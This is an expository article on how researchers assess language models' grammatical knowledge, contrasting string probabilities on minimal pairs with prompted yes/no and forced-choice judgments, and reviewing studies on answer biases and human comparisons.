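# Stated judgments and internal probabilities in language models

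## Token probabilities, prompted answers and minimal pairs

A language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Because it can also answer questions, researchers have two ways to find out what it has learned about a subject such as English grammar. They can ask it whether a sentence is grammatical and record the answer, which is called a prompted judgment. They can also compare the probability it assigns to the sentence with the probability it assigns to an ungrammatical variant, which is called direct measurement.

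Token probabilities and prompted answers often lead to different conclusions about the same sentence, even with the same model. This complicates the large claims that linguists have made about language models' knowledge using one method or the other. Researchers face the same choice of method when they test a model's judgments of whether an event is plausible or an answer is true.

### From tokens to the probability of a sentence

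Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers build the list of tokens, called the vocabulary, automatically. One widely used method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text into a new unit, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. According to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), the resulting vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most English words are a single token, usually including the space in front, while rare words are split into several. Other languages need more tokens per word. In the textbook's example, a 16-word sentence from a Spanish recipe becomes 33 tokens.

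The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a four-word vocabulary in their textbook draft. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

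The same numbers yield a probability for any sentence someone else has written. One feeds the sentence in, notes at each position the probability of the token that actually comes next, and multiplies. The product, the string probability, soon becomes tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(sentence) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens, and the bar means "given". The negative of a log probability is called the surprisal. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. Each additional bit halves the probability, so a token with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. The term is mathematical and does not imply that the machine feels surprise, as Katz (2026) notes in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*. In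 some studies, people take longer to read words with high surprisal, though researchers still dispute the extent of this link.

A short example shows the arithmetic. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Surprisal in "The keys are here" | Surprisal in "The keys is here" |
|---|---|---|
| The | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| keys | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| are / is | 2 bits (probability 1/4) | 6 bits (probability 1/64) |
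| here | 5 bits (probability 1/32) | 4 bits (probability 1/16) |
| Whole sentence | 21 bits | 24 bits |

The log probabilities are −21 and −24, so the grammatical sentence is 2³, or eight, times as probable as the other. At the verb alone the ratio is sixteen to one. The last word halves it, because this imaginary model assigns "here" a higher probability after "is" than after "are". A researcher who measures at the verb will therefore report a different margin from one who measures over the whole sentence, and if the margins were smaller, the two could disagree about which version is more probable. The grammatical sentence is an ordinary one of four words, yet its probability is only about one in two million, a figure that means little unless it is compared with another sentence's.

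### What happens when a model is asked

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters to lower the average surprisal of the next token across a very large collection of text. This produces a base model. Given a question, a base model continues the text in whatever way its training makes probable, which may or may not be an answer. Developers then usually train it further on examples of instructions paired with suitable responses, and often also on pairs of responses that people have marked as better and worse. This further training produces an instruction-tuned model.

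Both kinds of model still compute a probability distribution over the next token at each step, so a prompted judgment is itself a probability measurement, taken on a different piece of text. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with sentiment classification, giving the model the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. A prompted judgment measures the probability of a word such as "Yes" given everything that precedes it, including the sentence under test, the wording of the question, any worked examples, and the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text). A change to any of these can change the verdict.

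A model's answer can be collected in two ways. The first is to let the model generate it. Chatbots normally pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a model that gives "Yes" only a slightly higher probability than "No" will answer "No" almost half the time. Lowering a setting called temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and near zero the program almost always picks the most probable one. The second way is to read off the probabilities of the candidate answers without generating text. "Yes" and "yes", with or without a leading space, can be separate tokens that divide the probability among them. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) adds up such variants, then divides the total for "Yes" by the combined total for "Yes" and "No".

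A common example in this field is the sentence opening "The keys to the cabinet", where the next verb must be "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. Hu and Levy (2023) use it in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* to compare direct measurement with a prompted question. The last two rows of the table show their other question formats applied to the same sentence.

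| Method | What the model receives | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | "The keys to the cabinet" | P("are") and P("is") |
| Prompted next word | The same words in quotation, and a question about which word is most likely to follow | P("are") and P("is") |
| Yes/no judgment | One complete sentence, and a question about whether it is good English | P("Yes") and P("No") |
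| Forced choice | Both complete sentences, numbered, and a question about which is better | P("1") and P("2") |

A model that did the prompted next-word task perfectly would produce exactly the probabilities found by direct measurement but, as Hu and Levy point out, a model isn't guaranteed to do so. Forced choice is even further removed from direct measurement, since the digits "1" and "2" are connected to keys or cabinets only through the question.

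Results also depend on the scoring rule, which differs between studies. For yes/no judgments, Hu and Levy require "Yes" to be more probable than "No" for the good sentence and less probable than "No" for the bad one. White and Arase require only that "Yes" has a larger share of the probability for the good sentence than for the bad one. A model that generally favors "Yes" can do well under the second rule while scoring no better than chance under the first.

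Direct measurement requires access to token probabilities, which companies that offer their models only through a paid interface may withhold. OpenAI, for example, removed the option to obtain arbitrary token probabilities from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted. Without that access, researchers may only be able to prompt the model for its judgment.

### Minimal pairs

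The sentences in the table above form a minimal pair because they differ in one respect, and that difference makes one acceptable and the other not. Linguists collected human judgments on such pairs long before anyone tried them on machines. For language models, their main use is to control for other influences on a sentence's probability, such as its length, how common its words are and how likely the situation is. In a good pair, these are the same or nearly the same for both sentences.

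Minimal pairs don't control for every difference between two sentences. "Is" may be a more frequent word than "are", and a model could score well on singular subjects for that reason alone. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to pair both singular and plural subjects with both verb forms, so that a general preference for one form gives the model no advantage.

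The test entered work on neural networks through Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word. The authors took about 1.35 million present-tense verbs from Wikipedia, and paid special attention to sentences in which a noun of the opposite number stands between subject and verb, as "cabinet" does. They call such a noun an attractor. They then trained small networks of the same type in several ways:

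- A network trained to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural made 0.83% errors.
- A network trained on sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical made 2.5%.
- A network trained only to predict the next word, which they tested by checking whether the correct verb form had the higher probability, made 6.78%. With several attractors it did worse than chance.

In this early comparison, explicit judgment did better than probability. The result bears only loosely on the present question, however, because the judgments came from a separate network trained on many thousands of labeled examples, and nobody asked the language model itself a question. Linzen and colleagues concluded instead that predicting words does not by itself teach a network subject-verb agreement. They found support in a far larger language model from Google, which still chose the wrong verb form in 28.5%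 of sentences with one attractor.

Two years later, Gulordava and colleagues contradicted that conclusion by showing that LSTMs trained only to predict words could handle agreement well in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) takes this result as evidence that prediction alone can teach a good deal of syntax.

Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, moved from comparing single verbs to comparing whole sentences because many errors can't be traced to one word. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical, but "Most students have ever lived here" is not, because "most" and "ever" don't work together. Comparing two candidate words for one position cannot detect this kind of error. They generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates, covering agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself",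 and words like "ever" that need a negative context.

Minimal-pair tests compare the probabilities of two sentences because no single cut-off can have every grammatical sentence above it and every ungrammatical one below it. Probabilities sum to one, so only a finite number of sentences can lie above any fixed positive value, but a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences.

*BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), became the standard test. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, called paradigms, grouped under twelve grammatical phenomena. These range from simple agreement ("These casseroles disgust Kayla" against "These casseroles disgusts Kayla") to islands, which are restrictions on forming questions ("Which bikes is John fixing?" against "Which is John fixing bikes?"). A script generates the sentences by filling templates written by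 linguists with items from a vocabulary of over 3,000. Both sentences in a pair contain the same number of vocabulary items. A model scores a point when it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher string probability, so guessing yields 50%.

As a check, paid workers recruited online did the same task. Their majority choice matched the benchmark's labels 96.4% of the time, and individual workers matched them 88.6% of the time. GPT-2, the best model in the original study, scored 81.5% overall, with 99.6% on agreement between a reflexive pronoun and its antecedent but only 70.6% on islands. Warstadt and colleagues also compared scoring the whole sentence with scoring at the critical word. The results were similar overall, but one model, Transformer-XL, did much worse on agreement when the whole sentence counted, apparently because the words after the verb overturned a correct preference, as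 "here" does in the invented example.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's template-generated sentences for their limited structural variety and implausible meanings. The implausibility matters less here, since both sentences in a pair are usually implausible to the same degree, but the lack of variety limits what a high score can show. Researchers have still adapted the design for many languages. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian version, lists counterparts in Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch, Turkish, Irish and Italian. The English test is still not trivial for newer models. When White and Arase regenerated all 67 paradigms with new, common words, seven open base models scored between about 76% and 79%.

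### When the two measures disagree

Suppose a model assigns "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", but rejects the sentence with "are" as bad English when asked. Three explanations are possible.

The model may lack knowledge of agreement. Its wrong answer would then reflect the model accurately, and its correct probabilities would come from something shallower, such as the statistics of common word sequences. Those statistics can be enough to score well on some tests. BLiMP's simplest baseline, which predicts each word from the previous four and does not represent subjects, scored 79.5% on irregular verb forms, though only 61.2% overall.

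Alternatively, the model may have the knowledge but not show it when prompted. To answer the prompt, it also has to assess a quoted sentence and express the result as an answer such as "Yes" or "2". It may fail to do this even when the probabilities it assigns to ordinary text follow the rule. Hu and Levy favor this reading of their results, and argue that a bad answer to a prompt cannot by itself establish that a model lacks specific linguistic knowledge.

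The remaining possibility is that the probability reflects something other than grammar. Futrell and Mahowald compare the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" with the grammatical sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired". GPT-2 assigns the first a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the second about 2⁻⁵⁵, which makes the first about 64 times as probable, because its words are more common. A model that chose the second when asked which was better English would be correct, even though its answer would contradict its own string probabilities.

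## Prompted judgments compared with direct probabilities

A metalinguistic judgment is a prompted judgment about a piece of language, such as whether a sentence is good English or which word is most likely to come next. By 2023 some linguists were relying on such judgments alone. Roni Katzir, for example, asked ChatGPT which of two English sentences was better formed, and argued partly from its answers that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. Hu and Levy tested whether such answers match the probabilities the same models assign.

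### Hu and Levy's experiments

Hu and Levy tested each of six models on four tasks. Three were versions of Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters. The other three came from OpenAI: text-curie-001, a GPT-3 model trained only to predict text; text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model with further supervised training; and text-davinci-003, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models.

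| Task | Material | Example | Direct measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 simple factual sentences; 222 openings of news articles from March 2023 | "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large …" | Log probability of the actual last word, "wings" |
| Word comparison | 395 pairs that differ in the last word | "The archer released the arrow" / "interview" | Which word is more probable |
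| Sentence judgment | 390 pairs from BLiMP and 345 from SyntaxGym, another set of grammar tests | "Every child has studied" / "Every child have studied" | Which sentence is more probable |
| Sentence comparison | The same pairs | The same | The same |

The news articles were almost certainly too recent to be in the models' training data, so memorization is unlikely. Flan-T5 was trained to fill in missing stretches of text, so Hu and Levy needed a substitute for string probability. They hid each word of the sentence in turn and added up the log probabilities of the hidden words.

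They compared the direct measurement with three prompts, which differ in how much text separates the sentence from the answer. For word prediction, the simple question asks which word is most likely to come next and ends with the sentence, so the answer follows immediately. The instruction begins "You are a helpful writing assistant" and phrases the question as a command. The complex question gives the sentence first, then asks for the best next word and ends with "Answer:".

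Direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as prompting. Hu and Levy also checked whether the two methods agreed on individual items. For word prediction, they correlated the two methods' log probabilities for the actual last word. For the other tasks, they correlated the strength of each method's preference for the better word or sentence. The table shows these correlations averaged over models and datasets, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

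| Task | Simple question | Instruction | Complex question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Word comparison | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Sentence judgment | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sentence comparison | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Hu and Levy drew four conclusions:

- Prompted judgments and direct measurements are not the same thing.
- Direct measurements generally perform as well or better.
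- Prompted accuracy rises when a model sees both sentences of a minimal pair together. This held for every model that scored above chance.
- Agreement between the methods weakens as the task and the prompt move away from predicting the next word.

For sentence comparison, the correlations were between 0.39 and 0.49 for the four more capable models, but zero or negative for the smallest Flan-T5 model and text-curie-001. This suggests that the average agreement is weak partly because some models could hardly do the prompted task.

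Prompting did well in a few cases. In word prediction, the smallest Flan-T5 did best with the instruction, and the largest did relatively well with the complex question, as did the two GPT-3.5 models in word comparison. In a small follow-up in Mandarin Chinese, text-davinci-003 identified the better sentence about 80% of the time when asked, but only about 60% by string probability. OpenAI had optimized the model for English, and Hu and Levy suggest that it may score a Chinese sentence badly in isolation but benefit from the Chinese text in a prompt. If they are right, the lower result reflects a weakness in the probability measure.

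The sentence-judgment task favors the direct method, which could compare the two sentences, while each prompted judgment had to be correct on its own. The sentence-comparison task is fairer, and direct measurement generally did better there too. The study was also limited to three prompts, none with worked examples, and it tested no chat models. Hu and Levy don't reject prompting altogether, noting that some questions, such as which of two sentences is more plausible but less grammatical, would be hard to translate into probabilities.

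In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) defend prompting as the behavioral science of language models. They argue that researchers discovered by prompting that models can learn a task from a few examples and reason better when asked to show their steps. This is a good argument for using prompts to discover what a model can do, but a failed prompt doesn't prove that the model can't do the task, since another prompt might have worked.

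### Scoring yes/no, forced-choice and rating prompts

A bias toward "Yes" shows why the choice between Hu and Levy's scoring rule and White and Arase's matters. Suppose a model gives the following hypothetical probabilities.

| Sentence | P("Yes") | P("No") | Verdict taken alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sentence | 0.9 | 0.1 | "Yes", correct |
| Bad sentence | 0.8 | 0.2 | "Yes", wrong |

Hu and Levy's measure, called balanced accuracy, averages the share of good sentences that the model accepts and the share of bad sentences that it rejects. Here the shares are 100% and 0%, so the model scores 50%. But if the researcher compares the two values of P("Yes"), as White and Arase do, the model is right. It distinguishes the two sentences, and its only error is where it puts the cut-off between "Yes" and "No". The comparison is the better test of what the model has learned about grammar. Someone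 with only one sentence to check can't make that comparison, so the 50% score is a good reason for them to be wary of the model's answer.

A forced-choice prompt needs no cut-off, but one sentence has to come first, and the model may favor that position or its label. Hu and Levy therefore ran each prompt in both orders and averaged the results. In terms of probabilities, the averaged score of the good sentence is

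score(good) = ½ × [P("1" | good sentence first) + P("2" | good sentence second)]

Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.9 when the good sentence comes first and 0.8 when it comes second. In the second order, "2" gets only 0.2, so the model picks the bad sentence. Averaging the good sentence's probabilities across both orders gives (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55, against 0.45 for the bad one. This cancels the bias toward "1" and ranks the two sentences correctly. Counting correct choices in each order would again give 50%.

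When a language model is prompted to rate something on a scale, it usually writes a whole number, which hides small differences. Multiplying each possible rating by its probability and adding the results gives a more precise rating. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) applies this method to ChatGPT's ratings of academic research, from one to four stars. In one run the model wrote 3, with a probability of 90% on 3 and 10% on 4, so its weighted rating was 3.1. In another run of the same query it again wrote 3, but the probabilities were 82% and 18%, so the weighted rating was 3.18. A commercial service can therefore return slightly different probabilities for identical input.

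### Scoring a sentence inside a template

Direct measurement can also include some guidance for the model. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, placed each sentence after an introduction such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" and computed the log probability of the whole text. The model answers no question. Because the introduction comes first and is the same for both sentences, its own probability cancels out, and the method in effect compares

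log P(good sentence | introduction) with log P(bad sentence | introduction)

If the model has learned that grammatical sentences follow such an introduction, the good sentence should gain more from it than the bad one.

Ide and colleagues compared nine methods on BLiMP and on CLiMP, a Chinese benchmark of 16,000 minimal pairs. For each language, they used three large base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and averaged the results over five wordings of each template and prompt. The table gives the percentage of BLiMP pairs that each model judged correctly under four of the methods. The yes/no method here compares P("Yes") for the two sentences, as White and Arase do.

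| Model | String probability | Template | Forced choice (A or B) | Yes/no, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, base | 79.6 | 84.4 | 77.4 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3, tuned | 77.1 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 88.9 |
| Mixtral, base | 82.5 | 84.0 | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| Mixtral, tuned | 82.3 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2, base | 80.4 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2, tuned | 79.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 86.8 |

The template scored 0.4 to 6.4 percentage points higher than plain string probability for every model in both languages. In English, comparing yes/no answers did best for five of the six models, and two of those scores were slightly above the 88.6% that individual human workers achieved. In Chinese, the template did best for every model, and comparing yes/no answers did worse than plain string probability for five of the six.

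Ide and colleagues conclude that Hu and Levy judged prompting too harshly because they tried only basic prompts. But Ide and colleagues also changed the models and the scoring rule, so their experiment can't establish this. Hu and Levy found that prompts work better when the model sees both sentences, whereas Ide and colleagues found that forced-choice prompts, which show both, did worse than yes/no prompts in every case except the base version of Llama-3 in English. The scoring rule probably explains this apparent contradiction. Hu and Levy scored each yes/no verdict separately, while Ide and colleagues compared P("Yes") for the two sentences, which already gives the advantage of a minimal pair without the labels "A" and "B".

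The template and the yes/no prompt also work best on different parts of grammar. For most models, the yes/no prompt did better on subject-verb agreement and on binding, the rules for which noun a word like "himself" can refer to. The template did better on quantifiers and on ellipsis, which is leaving out words the listener can supply. When Ide and colleagues took a majority vote of three yes/no prompts and two templates, base Qwen2 reached 90.2% on BLiMP, higher than with either method alone, so a single method understates what a model has learned.

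Both methods were less accurate on pairs in which the bad sentence only reorders the words of the good one, such as "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?" Average accuracy was 71.6% on these pairs and 87.9% on the rest, while people scored 83.1% and 89.7%. When a model fails with both direct measurement and prompting, missing knowledge becomes a more likely explanation than a badly chosen method.

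### Biases toward "yes" and "no"

People tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Language models can also be biased toward answering yes, as Dentella and colleagues reported for questions about grammar, but the direction of the bias varies.

Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, measured it in 16 open models from four families. They turned two tests of world knowledge into yes/no questions, half with the answer "yes" and half with "no". One set has questions such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other gives a context first, for example that Chao is making Yan's job easier, and then asks whether Chao is helping Yan. Bhatt and Ivanova define the bias as

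bias = (number of "yes" answers − number of "no" answers) / number of questions

which runs from −1 for a model that always answers "no" to +1 for one that always answers "yes". Without worked examples in the prompt, all four families leaned toward "yes" on the first set, but three of them leaned toward "no" on the second. Worked examples reduced the bias in three families, and instruction-tuned versions were less biased on average than base versions.

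They then tried two corrections. In the first, they measured the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" without a question and subtracted them from the log probabilities for each question. This often overcorrected, and in one setting it cut average accuracy by 13%. In the second, they averaged the log probabilities of "yes" and of "no" over four-fifths of the questions, found the shift that would make the two averages equal, and applied it to the remaining fifth.

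In the worked example, the odds of "Yes" are 9 to 1 for the good sentence and 4 to 1 for the bad one. The second correction would move the cut-off to the midpoint of these odds on a logarithmic scale, 6 to 1, or a P("Yes") of about 0.86. The good sentence, at 0.9, would still get a "Yes", but the bad one, at 0.8, would now get a "No".

This second correction removed nearly all the bias in Bhatt and Ivanova's tests, and average accuracy rose by 1% to 7%. The small gain suggests that bias had hidden some knowledge but did not cause most of the errors, although some families improved more. The method also requires knowing that half the answers should be "yes", which a user with ordinary questions doesn't know.

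Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, wording each question in several ways. A neutral version asked, for example, whether a clause was "Valid" or "Void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed. In English, turning the neutral question into a yes/no question raised the number of answers against the first option by 31% to 203%. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and concluded that in English the models lean toward "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

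Braun's counts support this conclusion only weakly. A model with consistent opinions would answer "no" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" for each of the 3,394 English items. GPT-4o answered "no" 3,453 times across the two forms, slightly more than a consistent model would. The other four models answered "no" between 2,374 and 2,712 times, so they leaned toward "yes". The neutral version always listed the same option first, so a preference for the first option may explain part of the change Braun observed.

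The problem persists in newer models. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini, 14,320 questions about what follows from words like "probably" and "might". For instance, if someone is probably going to a party, it follows that he might go, but not that he certainly will. They switched off step-by-step reasoning or kept it to a minimum where possible. Their main score, the floor, is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "no". A model's floor is 0 if it always gives the same answer and 0.5 if it answers at random.

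Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. The smallest Qwen3 model answered 54.8% of all questions correctly but had a floor of 0.095, because it nearly always answered "yes". Claude Opus 4.7 answered 75.6% correctly, had a floor of 0.57, and leaned toward "no".

Some of the questions were ambiguous. Accuracy was 29.2% on questions beginning "Does it not follow that" and between 48.8% and 58.4% on the other negated forms. A person may answer "yes" to the first kind to mean that it does follow, so not all of the answers marked wrong are clear errors. But even when Hasan and colleagues left out the negated questions, only ten models had a floor above 0.5.

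### The order and labels of the options

Forced choice has a similar weakness. Ide and colleagues assigned the good sentence to A or B at random, so an unbiased and accurate model would choose A about half the time. Base Mixtral chose A in 70.1% of the English pairs, and tuned Llama-3 chose it in 72.8% of the Chinese pairs, but base Qwen2 chose it in only 35.9% of the Chinese pairs. Random assignment keeps such a bias from raising the score, but the bias lowers accuracy whenever it overrides a correct preference. Averaging the probabilities over both orders, as in the formula above, can recover some of these preferences.

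A formatting example can introduce a preference for one label. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model opinion questions preceded by a dummy question with the line "Answer: C". Based on the probabilities of the option letters, the model chose C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under an instruction without the example. The example was meant only to show the format, and opinion questions have no correct answer that could explain the change.

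### First-token probabilities and written answers

Wang and colleagues mainly studied a more basic problem with taking the most probable option letter at the start of a reply as the model's answer, as researchers often do. An instruction-tuned model may instead begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer, and the most probable letter at the first position may differ from the one the model later gives.

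One study compared the most probable first letter with the written answer in six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. The models answered 414 questions about public issues, and a separate model trained to classify their written replies matched human labels 99% of the time. The two answers differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and in as few as 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much of the mismatch but not all of it. The results were similar on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

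| Model | Mismatch on MMLU | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

First-token scoring lowered every model's score, by more than six percentage points for each of the two smaller Llama 2 models. Hu and Levy's prompted scores also come from answer-token probabilities, so in principle they have the same weakness. However, Hu and Levy did not test chat models, which are the most likely to begin an answer with a preamble.

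Wang and colleagues also put the options of each opinion question in ten orders. For five of the six models, the written answers were at least as consistent as the first-token choices. *Look at the Text* (2024) also finds that written answers are more robust to changes in the prompt, except in a model whose first-token choices match its text. Wang and colleagues counted a refusal as an answer, so a model that refused a question in every order was perfectly consistent. Refusals may therefore account for some of the consistency they found.

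*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes another way the first token can be misread. In the reply "A possible answer could be C", the first token, "A", matches an option letter but is only the English article. The paper proposes prefilling, in which the researcher writes the opening words of the reply so that an option letter is the natural next token.

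Choosing tokens at random also causes mismatches. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of how language models use pronouns, derives a minimum rate of disagreement between results read from probabilities and results from generated text. This minimum depends on how much more probable the top token is than the others.

Many studies divide the probability of one answer token by the total for all valid answers, as Ide and colleagues do with "Yes" and "No". *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) calls the result the normalized probability, as distinct from the raw probability. Suppose the raw probability is 0.06 for "A" and 0.02 for "B", with the remaining 0.92 on openings such as "Sure". The normalized probability of "A" is then 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75. This shows that "A" is three times as probable as "B", but it does not show that the model will probably begin with neither. If a model reasons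 in writing before it answers, neither figure gives the probability of its final answer.

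## Do models' grammaticality judgments match those of people?

The experiments above scored models against labels written by researchers. Speakers don't always agree with such labels, so a model can be marked wrong for an answer that many people would also give. Since 2023, two groups of researchers, starting from the same 80 English sentences, have published opposite conclusions about how well models' judgments match people's.

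### Asking about 80 sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, used five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each of eight grammatical phenomena. These range from familiar rules such as subject-verb agreement to more obscure ones such as adverb order, where "Gary still perhaps drives to work" counts as ungrammatical.

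They asked ChatGPT, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence, which gave 800 answers per model. Hu and Levy also tested the two text-davinci models, which are versions of GPT-3.5. Eighty native speakers answered the same question by pressing C for correct or N for not correct. Each person judged the sentences for one phenomenon, so ten people judged each sentence.

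The models' grammaticality judgments were right 57.2% of the time. The models answered "yes" to 74.7% of the questions. text-davinci-003 answered "yes" to 89.1%, so it was almost always right about grammatical sentences and usually wrong about ungrammatical ones. No model beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. People did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and far better on ungrammatical ones.

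The models also changed their answers when asked about the same sentence repeatedly. On average, 1.84 of the ten answers to a sentence differed from the model's more frequent answer, out of a maximum of five. People were steadier on ungrammatical sentences and became more accurate with repetition. Dentella and colleagues argue that a model doesn't get tired or distracted, so if it had learned the rules, it should be at least as stable as a person.

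This argument doesn't account for the random sampling of tokens. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 every time, consecutive answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, make the similar point that a model's stability depends on its temperature setting. But random sampling doesn't explain the errors. When Dentella and colleagues counted only each model's more frequent answer to a sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose to 85.0%, and the models still did badly on ungrammatical sentences.

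### The same sentences as minimal pairs

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that asking a model whether a sentence is "grammatically correct" also tests whether it knows what that phrase means. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the relevant grammatical feature, and compared the probabilities of the two strings. The two GPT-3.5 models scored at or near 100% on everything except center embedding, where people were also below chance, at 47.1%.

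Center embedding places one clause inside another. In "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack", the clinic hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient, and the patient met Jack. "The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack" is missing a verb, but many readers don't notice.

Hu and colleagues also found that people accepted a sentence more often when it was less surprising to the model than its counterpart. The correlation was −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. These figures are less impressive than they look, because half of the sentences are grammatical and half are not. Any measure that separates the two halves will correlate with the answers of people who can also separate them, even if it can't explain differences within each half.

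Two later studies give better evidence that probabilities follow finer differences in people's ratings. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) compared surprisal with ratings of 80 verbs in constructions like "give someone a book", which sound odd with some verbs. The correlation was 0.79 for a Llama 2 model. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) examined questions that take a word out of one of two verb phrases joined by "and". People find some of these questions much better than others, and a probability measure in 25 open models had correlations of 0.54 to 0.80 with people's ratings.

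Finally, Hu and colleagues gave the models the same prompt that people had seen, with the instruction to answer C or N. The bias toward "yes" disappeared in text-davinci-003, but both older models stayed near chance, so the bias was not the only reason for text-davinci-003's poor answers. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, were more accurate than people by Dentella and colleagues' own labels.

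### The charge of double standards

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, made three objections to this reanalysis.

They first object to generalizing from a single task, since a model that matches people on one test may not have a human-like ability. They add that Hu and colleagues argued against a claim nobody had made, because the 2023 paper said only that three models could not judge grammaticality as well as people. But that paper also called the models "not sensitive to the violations behind ungrammatical prompts". The minimal pairs are good evidence against this broader claim, because the models' probabilities did respond to the violations.

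Their next objection is that Hu and colleagues call models human-like without a proper human comparison. Hu and colleagues compared probabilities from models with judgments from people, and nobody can read string probabilities from a person's brain. This is a fair criticism of the word "human-like". It matters less if the aim is to find out what a model has learned, because that doesn't require a method that also works on people. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns of the opposite mistake of holding models to human standards without justification and so missing abilities that differ from human ones.

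The charge of double standards is that people judged single sentences, while the models had the advantage of being tested on pairs. Leivada and colleagues argue that people don't need a second sentence for comparison, and that grammaticality, unlike acceptability, has no degrees, since a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't. They also argue that models have no sense of acceptability because they lack human preferences and social motives. The distinction between grammaticality and acceptability creates a problem for their own experiment, because if people judge acceptability and models can only judge grammaticality, as the 2023 paper also says, the same question measures different things in each.

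### Looking for a single cut-off

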